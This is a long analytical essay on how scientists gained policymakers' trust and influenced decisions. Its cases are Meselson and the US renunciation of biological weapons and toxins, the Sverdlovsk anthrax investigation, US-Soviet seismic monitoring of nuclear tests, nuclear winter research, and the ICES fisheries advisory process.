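The United States would probably have ended its offensive biological weapons programme without Meselson. By November 1969 the defence secretary, the State Department, the science adviser and Kissinger all wanted to end it, and most of them had reasons of their own.

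Laird seems the most important of these people. He asked for the review before Meselson's meeting of experts took place, and at a staff meeting that summer he objected to the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped together two separate programmes. He called them chemical warfare and biological research, which implied that the biological weapons had already gone. His support also made it easier for others to agree. Wampler describes a memo of 17 November in which a State Department official advised the secretary of state, William Rogers, to back Laird's position. Laird's support spared Nixon the large political risk of giving up a weapon against his defence secretary's wishes.

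The programme was easier to end because the weapons were of little use to the armed forces. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble persuading any of the services to buy them, partly because commanders could not work out how many aircraft an attack would need. Yet *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the programme, points out that Nixon ended it just when 25 years of work had finally succeeded. The weapons' low military value explains why the Pentagon gave up so much without a bigger fight, but not why Nixon renounced them in public instead of letting the budget run down. Publicity and the wish to discourage other countries explain that better.

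Laird had expected criticism of the programmes to grow, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was making it worse. Nixon enjoyed the credit for responding. The next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this, because Johnson lacked the confidence of the people and of world leaders. The British draft treaty, presented in Geneva that summer, also gave the government a practical reason to decide, because American diplomats at the United Nations had to take a position on it. Kissinger noted in his memo that they could support the treaty only if the United States limited itself to defensive research. But some officials saw no urgency, and the memo included the option of postponing a decision on the treaty.

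These explanations partly involve Meselson. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), he had earlier encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. So, independently of Kissinger's trust, he had helped create some of the public pressure that made Laird uneasy, and had been making a case inside government since 1963 that anyone who later needed it could use.

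The content of Meselson's paper on the Geneva Protocol also casts some doubt on the claim that the paper ended the programme. Meselson explains that the Protocol forbids using germ weapons first but lets a country develop and stockpile them. Nixon's order to destroy the stocks went much further than the Protocol and matched what the science advisers had recommended.

Meselson also wanted the Protocol to cover tear gas when armies used it to help inflict casualties. He had the same access to Kissinger as he had on biological weapons, a good command of the evidence, and an Army report that high concentrations could cause second-degree burns. But American forces in Vietnam were using about 100 tons of tear gas a month. Kissinger told him on 25 November that no major decision was likely until the war was over, and in July 1970 the administration still held that the Protocol allowed both tear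 gas and herbicides. Kissinger's trust in Meselson made no apparent difference here, which suggests that personal trust influenced policy only where the armed forces had little to lose.

### The toxin decision

The November announcement left out toxins, poisons that living things produce, such as the botulinum toxin that causes botulism. Toxins can't reproduce or start an epidemic. An official could class them either as chemical weapons, which the United States was keeping, or as biological weapons, which it had just renounced. The stockpile was small. Wampler lists 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial poison that causes temporary illness. The Joint Chiefs thought only the second was worth developing.

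At first the advice inside the White House went against Meselson. In December 1969 Guhin recommended treating toxins as chemicals and judging them by their usefulness as chemical weapons. DuBridge also thought toxins were chemicals, because they do not replicate. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a review.

Three weeks later, Meselson sent Kissinger *What Policy for Toxins?* It argues that the United States should choose the policy that best served its interests, rather than settle the question by definition. Nerve gas was better than toxins in almost every military respect. It acts faster and gets through the skin, so enemy soldiers have to wear cumbersome suits, whereas a mask is enough against toxins. A more poisonous toxin might reduce the weight of munitions needed by tens of tons a day, but the United States was already using thousands of tons a day in Vietnam. If the United States developed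 toxins successfully, poorer countries might copy them and gain a cheap way to attack cities. An active toxin programme would also require secret laboratories, which would give other governments less reason to believe that the germ programme had ended.

The paper's last argument was about the President's credibility. Meselson quoted a Washington Post editorial that said Nixon could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

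Kissinger passed the paper to his staff. Before a meeting with Meselson planned for 11 February, Guhin gave Kissinger a one-page outline that included the line about typhoid. Guhin also suggested asking Meselson how he would draw a lasting distinction between toxins and other chemicals. This fair and difficult question is a good example of an official's staff testing a trusted adviser instead of just accepting the advice.

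The choice then came down to three policies on toxins. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making them by any method. Laird's Defense Department wanted to keep only the option of making them by chemical synthesis, although the United States did not yet know how. Meselson recalls that the State Department wanted to give them up altogether, and that Kissinger recommended the Defense Department's middle position, perhaps to avoid a fight with Laird. Nixon chose to give them up altogether, and a decision memorandum of 20 February made this official.

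According to Meselson, Nixon and Kissinger were in Key Biscayne, Florida, and could not find Meselson's paper, so Kissinger telephoned Doty in the evening to ask for a copy. Late that night he called again to say they had found it and Nixon had decided. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on credibility had mattered to the President, who did not care much about toxins anyway.

Meselson was out to dinner that night, so this account is his memory of what Doty and Kissinger told him. Some details have changed over the years. He now remembers the editorial as contrasting botulism with nerve gas, which Nixon had not renounced, rather than with typhoid. But the documents from 1970 confirm that the paper reached Kissinger's staff, that they summarised the argument about credibility, and that Nixon made the decision Meselson wanted soon after.

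The toxin decision is better evidence of Meselson's influence than the main decision in November, when he was one of many people on the winning side. In February most of the Pentagon opposed him, and so did Kissinger, if Meselson remembers correctly. But the State Department agreed with him, and Nixon could have read the editorial's argument in the newspaper, so Statecraft's claim that Nixon ended toxin research "because of one man" goes too far. Kissinger's trust clearly did get the argument to the President at the right moment. The part that apparently persuaded Nixon was about politics, and Meselson had borrowed it from a journalist.

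### The treaty and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk

By July 1970 Laird had plans to destroy the stockpile, which included 220 pounds of anthrax, and to halve the roughly 20 million dollars a year spent on biological research. In 1972 the United States and more than 100 other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. However, a Senate investigation in 1975 found that the CIA had secretly kept 100 grams of anthrax and a collection of toxins, against Nixon's orders.

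The Soviet Union did far worse, signing the convention and then secretly expanding its own programme. Meselson had argued in the toxins paper that if the US convincingly renounced germ weapons, advocates of such weapons elsewhere could no longer use the excuse that the other side was making them. The renunciation did not have that effect in Moscow, perhaps partly because Soviet officials did not believe it. Wampler thinks the discovery of the CIA's stocks probably increased their suspicions.

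The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody a right to inspect. Meselson still thinks it is better than no treaty. His reason, which he learned from a Soviet negotiator, is that when a committee discusses whether to build such weapons, a treaty gives a member grounds to ask what will happen if other countries find out. This may well have restrained some governments, but it evidently did not restrain the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme.

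In the spring of 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, while American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The CIA consulted Meselson in 1980, and he considered the Soviet explanation plausible. He still did in 1988, when he helped bring Soviet doctors to the United States to present their account. The American suspicion was correct, but people who relied on Meselson's reputation had reason to doubt it.

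In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible, and Meselson led a team to the city to investigate. His wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, interviewed the families of the dead. The team mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979, shortly before people began to fall ill. Tissue that Russian pathologists had saved from the autopsies indicated that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson, Guillemin and their colleagues concluded in Science in 1994 that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site.

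Meselson deserves credit for doing the work that proved his earlier judgement wrong. His error is easy to understand, because infected meat does cause outbreaks of anthrax and the doctors seemed to have detailed medical evidence. But while Kissinger could test Meselson's reasoning in 1969 against the views of the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and the President's science advisers, Meselson was relying in 1988 on the Soviets' own account of an outbreak in a city he had not been able to visit.

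## American and Soviet scientists and the monitoring of nuclear tests

In July 1986, the Soviet government let American seismologists set up instruments around its main nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans wanted to show that outsiders could detect secret nuclear tests. An American environmental group ran their side, and Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, arranged the Soviet side.

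*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is the fullest recent account. Its three writers took part in the events and hope to encourage younger scientists to follow their example. Most reports of the private conversations come from them or from Velikhov, who died in 2024. Newspapers and voting records confirm the public events but can't show what Gorbachev thought.

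### Why the ban of 1963 left out underground tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, because the three countries could not agree on how to detect violations.

In the summer of 1958, American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed on a network of stations to monitor nuclear tests. When diplomats took over that October, the American delegation immediately presented new evidence that the network might need to be larger. It also asked whether a country could muffle a test by holding it in a huge cavern. According to a short history by William Sweet, printed with von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the Soviets found it hard to believe that the Americans would change their position purely because of new data. Soviet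 scientists had worked under tight political control, so the Soviets had some reason to suspect the same of others. The governments later argued over whether to allow three inspections a year or six.

Gorbachev reopened the question in August 1985 by halting Soviet tests and inviting the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. Von Hippel (2013) recalls it arguing that the Soviet Union had stopped only after deploying a new generation of warheads, that the United States still needed to test its own, and that nobody could verify a moratorium. Opponents of a ban also suggested that the Soviet Union could hide a test by setting off the bomb while the ground was still shaking from an earthquake.

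### Finding an explosion behind an earthquake

An earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault. In a moderate or large earthquake, the slip covers a wide area and takes some time, so most of the energy goes into slow vibrations. An underground explosion releases its energy from a small space in a fraction of a second, so a larger share goes into fast vibrations. A seismologist can therefore filter out the slow vibrations to find an explosion that an earthquake seemed to hide, much as turning down the bass on a recording makes a faint cymbal easier to hear.

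On 14 September 1979 a group of seismometers in Norway recorded a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. At frequencies between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations a second, only the earthquake is visible. Between 3.2 and 5.2, the earthquake's signal is much weaker, and a sharp spike appears after it. The spike came from an explosion at Semipalatinsk, some 4,000 kilometres from the instruments. The explosion was about half a kiloton, a few per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

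In 2013 von Hippel described this as a chemical explosion, but he and his co-authors now describe it as a nuclear test. The method detected the explosion either way, but the discrepancy points to a limit, since a seismogram can show that a small explosion occurred without showing whether it was nuclear.

Rock absorbs high-frequency vibrations over shorter distances than low-frequency ones, so stations close to a test site pick up more high-frequency vibrations than distant stations do. The American team chose seismometers that could record these vibrations, and later placed them in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface. Scientists from both countries also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the rock carried vibrations.

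### From Pugwash to Gorbachev's adviser

American and Soviet scientists had been discussing arms control in private since the first Pugwash conference in 1957. These talks sometimes served as an unofficial channel between governments. In 1964 American scientists argued to their Soviet counterparts that defences against missiles would not work and would speed up the arms race. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government of this, which contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Velikhov later took over Artsimovich's post as head of Soviet fusion research and Millionshchikov's as a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

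In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a vast missile defence, which critics called Star Wars. Velikhov formed a committee of Soviet scientists, which asked American scientists in an open letter whether they had changed their minds about such defences. Only the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a small organisation founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project, replied directly. The FAS was taking part in a partial boycott of scientific contacts with the Soviet Union over its treatment of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, but in November 1983 it sent four people to Moscow, including its chairman, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel.

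In an interview in von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), *Citizen Scientist*, von Hippel says that the American scientists had never heard of Gorbachev and only hoped that their Soviet hosts were influential. In December 1984 the Communist Party asked Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev on a trip to Britain, and Velikhov became a close adviser. Three months later Gorbachev was leading the Soviet Union. The Americans were lucky that Velikhov gained this influence, but they could make use of it because they had already spent over a year getting to know him, when there was no obvious reward for doing so.

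Thomas Cochran, the other American author of the 2026 account, came to the subject separately, as a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. He assumed nobody would listen to an environmentalist about nuclear weapons, so he and the analyst William Arkin first compiled a reference book on the American arsenal. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), recorded for Columbia University, he stresses that the book contained no opinions. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, praised it in the New York Times.

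In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters asking Reagan and Gorbachev to let private scientists monitor both countries' test sites. A Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on the United States to join the moratorium. Cochran thought this ruined the idea and turned to the scientists instead.

### The agreement of May 1986

Velikhov had already suggested to von Hippel, at a conference in Copenhagen in the autumn of 1985, that outsiders might verify the Soviet moratorium. In April 1986 von Hippel went to Moscow with members of an international parliamentarians' group to see the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two sides exchanged prepared statements and polite replies, and von Hippel could not tell whether the meeting had achieved anything. The visitors then saw Velikhov, who began by asking if they had any good ideas. They agreed to hold a workshop the following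 month.

Three groups brought plans to the workshop. The parliamentarians' plan could go ahead only if the United States joined the moratorium. A government seismologist, Jack Evernden, had designed a monitoring system, but the Reagan administration was not going to let his agency take part. The NRDC's plan needed only the Soviet Academy's participation. Velikhov sent his guests to Leningrad for a couple of days while he sought official approval. When they returned, they drafted an agreement with his staff in an afternoon, and Velikhov and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed it that evening. It provided for three stations around each country's main test site. American foundations soon gave a million dollars.

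Political scientists call a group like this an epistemic community, meaning experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about how a problem works. The shared beliefs help explain how people from hostile countries could design a project so quickly. But the shared aim gave outsiders reason to be suspicious, because nearly everyone involved already wanted a test ban. The instruments reduced this problem, since a seismologist who opposed a ban could examine the same recordings.

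DeWind also took care not to surprise his own government. Before the workshop, he and Cochran briefed State Department officials, including Deputy Secretary John Whitehead, whom DeWind knew. Whitehead wrote back asking them to keep American policies in mind. He neither endorsed the trip nor told them not to go, and they took this as permission.

### "Sorry, boss"

The seismologists reached Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment. They learned that Velikhov was in hospital and that they had no permission to travel to Kazakhstan. Cochran negotiated a memorandum that described recording nuclear tests as "not necessary" to the research. This was an odd concession for a project about detecting tests, but it gave Soviet officials a text they could approve. By 9 July the team was setting up temporary instruments about 180 kilometres from the test site.

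Gorbachev then put the project to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, where hardliners strongly objected to letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activity. Velikhov told von Hippel that Gorbachev privately suggested to him after the meeting that they should not proceed. Velikhov said he answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

If the story is accurate, Gorbachev's trust in Velikhov worked in an unusual way. Velikhov brought the Americans in without all the necessary permissions instead of persuading Gorbachev to admit them, and Gorbachev accepted the result and kept him as an adviser. Gorbachev could still have expelled the team, but that would have embarrassed him in front of the world's press. Most governments would regard acting without full permission like this as an abuse of an adviser's position, and it is hard to recommend even though it turned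 out well.

Later that month von Hippel explained the 1979 seismogram to Gorbachev at a meeting of scientists in Moscow. Gorbachev was reserved, but the story was on the front page of Pravda the next day. Von Hippel suspects that Velikhov's committee chose him because "Chairman of the Federation of American Scientists" sounded like the head of all American scientists, although the federation had only a few thousand members. Officials who cannot judge the science often go by titles, and this one was misleading, even though the seismology was sound.

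### The same evidence in Washington

Reagan's officials could see the same recordings but did not change their minds. For some of them, verification had never been the main reason to oppose a ban. Colonel Ed Nawrocki worked for Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defence and a leading opponent of arms control. In a remark that von Hippel quotes from a history of the project, Nawrocki said the office had made verification its main public objection because Perle considered it a "showstopper". He complained that the NRDC was out to undermine that argument.

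The administration wanted new warheads and needed tests to develop them, so better evidence could not have persuaded Perle's office, however much it trusted the seismologists. The project made the administration's position harder to defend in public, because officials now had to argue openly for testing. Perle also made it difficult for Soviet scientists to visit the stations in Nevada by demanding that they first attend a presentation on a rival measuring technique that American weapons laboratories favoured. The Soviet seismologists finally came in 1988.

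Velikhov's committee calculated that the Soviet Union could defeat Reagan's proposed missile defence system with countermeasures that cost far less than the system itself. Gorbachev adopted this approach instead of building a matching system. Von Hippel judged that the committee's direct effect on the American debate was negligible.

Gorbachev's and Reagan's aims explain most of the difference in how they responded to the scientists. Gorbachev had halted his tests before anyone proposed the stations and wanted the Americans to stop too, so his physicists were offering him a way to get something he already wanted. The Reagan administration would have had to give up its own plans to act on the same evidence. Gorbachev also trusted his physicists, while Reagan's officials did not trust the NRDC, but trust probably had more influence on how far Gorbachev would go in opening a secret site to foreigners.

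The stations could help confirm that the Soviet Union was not testing, but they were switched off when it did test. Gorbachev extended the moratorium four times, until 1 January 1987, and then offered to continue it if the United States also refrained. After an American test in early February, he considered himself free to resume. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reported that the Soviet authorities told the Americans in Kazakhstan to switch off their equipment for at least three days. Cochran had unsuccessfully asked Gorbachev in person to let it run.

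### Did the stations change votes in Congress?

On 8 August 1986, a month after the seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviet Union kept to its own moratorium and accepted on-site verification. Edward Markey, a Democrat who wanted a ban, held up the project's first seismogram in the chamber. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Atom Test Moratorium* (1986) reported that neither the Senate nor Reagan was expected to agree, and the measure did not become law.

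Von Hippel and his co-authors write that the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House. It must have helped, since it gave supporters an answer to the claim that the Soviet Union would never allow inspection. But the House was already moving toward support for a test ban. Both chambers had passed resolutions in 1986 urging Reagan to reopen talks on a full ban, according to *Nuclear Test Ban*, a League of Conservation Voters voting record. Nobody knows how many members would have voted differently without the seismogram.

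Later votes offer a rough check. Von Hippel remembers pressure from Congress growing steadily stronger, but the margins in the House at first went the other way:

| House vote on limiting tests | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1986 | 234 | 155 | 60% |
| 1987 | 234 | 187 | 56% |
| April 1988 | 214 | 186 | 54% |
| 1992 | 237 | 167 | 59% |

Support fell after the Soviet Union resumed testing, although the American stations were still in Kazakhstan. This proves little, because the bills and the members differed, but Soviet behaviour may have mattered more to some members than whether the United States could monitor it. The project did affect the wording of the legislation, where the scientists' idea became a condition. The 1987 proposal required the Soviet Union to let American scientists install seismic equipment on its territory, as the Los Angeles Times' *House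 Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests* reported.

### The law of 1992 and the treaty

In August 1992 the Senate also voted for a nine-month halt. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* attributed the surprisingly large majority partly to Sam Nunn, the respected chairman of the Armed Services Committee, who supported limits despite some misgivings. President George H. W. Bush signed the measure in October, just before an election, as part of an energy and water funding bill. The law allowed at most 15 tests after the halt, for safety and reliability, and none after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested. It also required the government to negotiate a complete ban.

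By this time the Soviet Union no longer existed. That summer, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that members of Congress who wanted to stop testing were pointing to the Soviet collapse. The collapse explains the timing better than seismograms from 1986 do. The monitoring project had weakened one objection, which made it easier for Congress to act when the main reason for testing disappeared.

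Scientists were more directly involved in the next decision. In May 1993 von Hippel and two other physicists, Sidney Drell and Ray Kidder, joined a two-day meeting with leaders of the Energy Department and its weapons laboratories. Afterwards the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, concluded that the United States needed none of the 15 permitted tests. The country has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992.

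Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Tonga's ratification in 2026 brought the number of parties to 179, according to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and India. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Countries have nevertheless conducted fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, after more than 2,000 between 1945 and 1996.

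That restraint is now under strain. In late 2025 President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would resume testing only if the United States did first. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, said in the Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) that its monitoring network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. Very small tests are still disputed, and von Hippel and colleagues call the seismic evidence for possible Chinese tests ambiguous and point out that Washington has offered none for Russian ones. Still, the treaty's main obstacle today is that governments are unwilling to ratify it.

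### Soviet scientists who contradicted their government

The scientists' later projects show more clearly why the Americans trusted their Soviet colleagues. In December 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union could detect nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them. Two months later Velikhov's committee showed that it was willing to contradict him when it brought a paper to a joint workshop in Florida that found no technical basis for the claim.

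Velikhov and Cochran then arranged an experiment. On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet physicists tested radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea that carried a nuclear-armed missile. A Soviet helicopter detected the warhead's neutrons from up to 70 metres away. This was impressive, but far short of the mile that one Soviet scientist had promised Velikhov.

Visits to secret sites also corrected American claims. The Pentagon had said that a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke the ABM Treaty and was meant to direct a missile defence. In 1987 Velikhov took members of Congress to see it, along with Cochran, who measured the spacing of its receivers. The location did break the treaty, as the Soviet government later admitted before tearing the radar down. But it was an early-warning radar, with a wavelength too long for directing a missile defence. The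 Pentagon had also described a laser weapon at another site, Sary Shagan, where visitors found low-powered lasers that one American weapons expert called "toys" after seeing von Hippel's pictures.

### Physicists, Gorbachev or a failing economy?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the main scholarly case that the scientists influenced Soviet policy. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he uses Russian archives and interviews to trace that influence from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. He concludes that international networks were at times crucial in moderating Soviet policy, because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. In a favourable review, Abrams (2001) attributes even the 1985 moratorium partly to such groups.

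In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) think that accounts like this underestimate the Soviet Union's economic decline. They argue that the more clearly economic pressure pointed to a policy, the less it mattered who proposed it. If a country can no longer afford an arms race, some adviser will come up with reasons to end it, and historians may then give the adviser too much credit. Robert English objected in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence* that Brooks and Wohlforth neglected the influence of Gorbachev and the reformers around him.

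The economic argument works well for missile defence, where the physicists recommended the cheap option to a government that was short of money and might well have chosen it without them. It works less well for the seismic stations, because economic weakness gave the Soviet Union a reason to want fewer weapons but didn't require anyone to let American environmentalists set up equipment in Kazakhstan. Brooks and Wohlforth pay special attention to Soviet hardliners, who felt the economic pressure but resisted the new ideas. If Velikhov's story is right, the hardliners strongly opposed the stations, which suggests that economic pressure alone would not have led the government to allow them.

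Gorbachev's aims are harder to separate from the scientists' influence. He announced the moratorium before the conversation in Copenhagen, and he had an obvious precedent in Khrushchev's moratorium of 1958. Velikhov had been advising him for months by then and may have encouraged it, but the participants' accounts don't show that he did. The physicists can most clearly take credit for the monitoring, because they had the idea, found the people and the money, and got the equipment to Kazakhstan before anyone in Moscow could stop it. They can take less credit for the American law, and only a little for the end of the Cold War.

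### Nuclear winter

Scientists presented another finding from the same period mainly to the public. In October 1983 Carl Sagan and other American researchers announced that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight after a nuclear war and cause a "nuclear winter". The technical paper appeared in Science that December. Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist on Velikhov's committee, discussed the idea on American television from Moscow, and Velikhov travelled to Washington for a hearing organised by Senator Edward Kennedy.

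The Soviet government was content to let its scientists publicise a danger that made American nuclear plans look reckless. In von Hippel's view, their studies, limited by weak computers, did more to spread concern abroad than to explain the phenomenon. Gorbachev said many years later that the research had spurred him to act. In a 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that such cooling was possible but did not see this as a reason to change American nuclear policy.

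Officials could check the seismologists' method by setting off a small explosion, but nobody can test predictions of nuclear winter, which depend on how much of a city burns, how much soot rises and how long it stays up. Congress asked for a new review in 2021. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major gaps in the data at every stage, with especially large uncertainty about the fires and their smoke, and recommended systematic comparisons of competing models. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided.

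The United Nations has also started a review of the effects of nuclear war, its first since 1988. Its panel of 21 experts will report in 2027, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The panel was still working in November 2026, when Pugwash (2026) published papers from a workshop on bringing such research to policymakers. Several nuclear-armed governments had shown little enthusiasm for the panel. When the General Assembly voted on whether to create it, France, Britain and Russia cast the only votes against, while the United States abstained and China voted in favour (Reaching Critical Will, *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*).

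## How a fisheries advice body has kept the trust of governments

Governments around the North Atlantic set new catch limits every year and ask the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) for advice on them, so fisheries scientists there do not have to create their own occasions to meet, as Velikhov and the American physicists did. Eight European countries founded ICES in 1902, and it now has 20 members. Sundqvist and Linke (2024), in *Making Science Relevant*, report that it advises on about 200 fish stocks a year. ICES is the best-studied case of an organisation earning governments' trust through routine contact, although governments often allow more fishing than it recommends.

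### From a request to published advice

ICES's most important client is the European Commission, which pays for the advice under a formal agreement. ICES and the client first agree on the question, the work required and the deadline. Scientists from national marine institutes then do the analysis. For a fish stock, they have traditionally worked backwards from the catch. They use the number of fish of each age that boats landed, and an estimate of how many died naturally, to calculate how many were in the sea and project how many will be there next year.

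At least two independent reviewers check the methods. Yearly advice is checked through a "benchmark", a re-examination of how scientists assess the stock, while special requests get a one-off review. A drafting group turns the results into a recommended catch in tonnes. An advisory committee, made up of one scientist appointed by each member government, then has to adopt the recommendation by consensus. ICES publishes the advice as soon as the client gets it, so the client has no time to ask for quiet changes. According to ICES's *How we work*, the authorities concerned can send observers to every step.

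These rules come from ten principles, which *Working Group on the Governance of Quality Management of Data and Advice* (Coad Davies, Craig and colleagues, 2023) sets out in full. The last principle forbids ICES from lobbying anyone to follow its advice.

### Fourteen ways to earn trust

For *Strategies for building and managing ‘trust’ to enable knowledge exchange* (2021), Cvitanovic, Shellock and colleagues interviewed staff of the ICES secretariat and scientists who help prepare its advice, but not the officials who receive it. The study therefore shows how people who want governments' trust think they earn it. The researchers drew 14 strategies from the interviews but did not sort them by the three levels of trust, so the grouping here is approximate.

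| Trust in | Strategies |
|---|---|
| People | Have regular contact; allow time for trust to form; listen and accept feedback; be mindful of local politics |
| The organisation | Do not advocate an outcome; demonstrate independence; do not defend the advice; use people with the right expertise; communicate successes |
| The process | Be transparent; acknowledge risks and limitations; control the quality of data; have the advice independently reviewed; provide the advice that the client requested |

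Interviewees brought up transparency most often, followed by not advocating an outcome.

Regular meetings probably help because an official who cannot assess a model of a fish stock can still notice whether a scientist answers the question, admits to not knowing something, and says the same thing over coffee as in the meeting. Interviewees wanted this contact to be face to face, and informal as well as formal. Karcher and Shellock cite earlier research in which six months of working together was often too short to establish a solid relationship.

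Open methods help even officials who never look at them. ICES is putting its data, methods and results online in a form that outsiders can rerun. Fishing associations and rival governments have a strong incentive to search them for mistakes, so officials can rely partly on these critics to find any. One interviewee cautioned that opening meetings to everyone does not make a process transparent unless the people there understand what is going on.

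Admitting uncertainty matters most when an estimate changes. In September 2025, ICES cut its recommended catch of north-east Atlantic mackerel by 70% in one year (ICES 2025). The stock had shrunk, and ICES was also advising lighter fishing to give the spawning fish an even chance of being above a critical level in 2027. But part of the cut came from a benchmark that had changed the scientists' view of the stock. Publishing this just before governments negotiated their quotas was awkward, but it would have been worse for ICES if a fishing lobby had discovered it first.

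Independence from funders is harder to arrange, because the governments that use the advice also pay for it and appoint the committee that approves it. ICES depends on governments collectively, but it can avoid depending on any one of them. A country that wants a higher recommended catch for its own fleet has to persuade 19 others, some of which compete with it for the same fish. ICES also asks experts to declare conflicts of interest.

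The rule against advocacy is easier to keep when governments have already agreed on the aim, which for fisheries is roughly to catch as much as a stock can sustain. ICES turns that aim into a tonnage, which Sundqvist and Linke point out is in effect a policy recommendation. Linke, Nielsen and Ramirez-Monsalve (2023), in *Roles for advisory science*, also found that ICES takes different roles for different kinds of request, so its practice varies more than the rule suggests.

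None of the 14 strategies deals directly with staff turnover. ICES protects against it mainly through paperwork. A new official in Brussels inherits a signed agreement, a delivery date and a set of published procedures, and can use the advice before meeting anyone who wrote it. But Coad Davies and colleagues found that people had trouble locating the many guidelines and seeing how they fitted together, and that the secretariat had no named person to manage the quality system.

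In a later study, *Navigating the stormy seas of building ‘trust’ as a boundary organisation*, Cvitanovic, Shellock and colleagues (2024) interviewed clients who request advice from ICES. The clients attributed their trust to its processes, their good relationships with it and their own ability to understand the advice. They trusted it less when the advice was poor, when they could not see how ICES had reached it, or when it went beyond what they had asked. This mostly agrees with what the scientists said in the earlier study, which makes that study more believable. It also suggests that researchers may lose a government's trust if they warn it about a danger it has not asked about.

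### Repairing trust after a mistake

Trust can take years to build and days to lose. An interviewee quoted by Cvitanovic and Shellock warned of "one small mistake that grows into a bigger mistake". The interviewees' method of repair has five steps:

1. Admit the mistake quickly, without getting defensive or blaming anyone else.
2. Find out why it happened and explain this to the people affected, in person if possible and all at once.
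3. Change the procedure so that it does not happen again, and monitor whether the change works.
4. Correct the advice, reissue it and explain what the correction means in practice.
5. Keep meeting, and accept that trust may take a long time to return.

After an error, officials want to know whether there are more like it. The advice body can answer that by diagnosing the error and changing its procedure, but not by apologizing. Explaining advice without defending it probably helps here too, since a scientist who never argued for a number can withdraw it with less embarrassment.

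Karcher and Shellock write that ICES has lost and regained trust several times, but they describe none of these episodes, so it is hard to tell whether the steps restored that trust. They also cite a warning from Lacey and colleagues that trust may never return after deliberate misconduct and is unlikely to recover fully after one big mistake.

### Do governments follow the advice?

Governments often do not follow the scientific advice on catches. For 2026, the advice was to catch no more than 174,357 tonnes of mackerel. Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland and the Faroe Islands noted this advice but agreed on 299,010 tonnes, 71% more, according to the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*. The European Union at first set a provisional quota in line with the advice. In March 2026, after failing to persuade the others to lower their limit, it adopted the same smaller reduction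 as they had, according to Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026*. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat* reports that mackerel catches had already exceeded the scientific advice by an average of 39% over 15 years.

Distrust of ICES is a poor explanation for why governments set mackerel quotas above its advice. For the same year, the United Kingdom and other coastal states agreed limits that followed ICES's advice for blue whiting and one stock of herring. With mackerel, the governments had no agreement that covered every fleet, so a country that held back would have left more fish for its rivals. Even the governments that exceeded the advice wanted to associate their decision with ICES. The Faroese announcement described the quota as in accordance with an ICES principle, which WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands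 agree to a 48% reduction* called striking.

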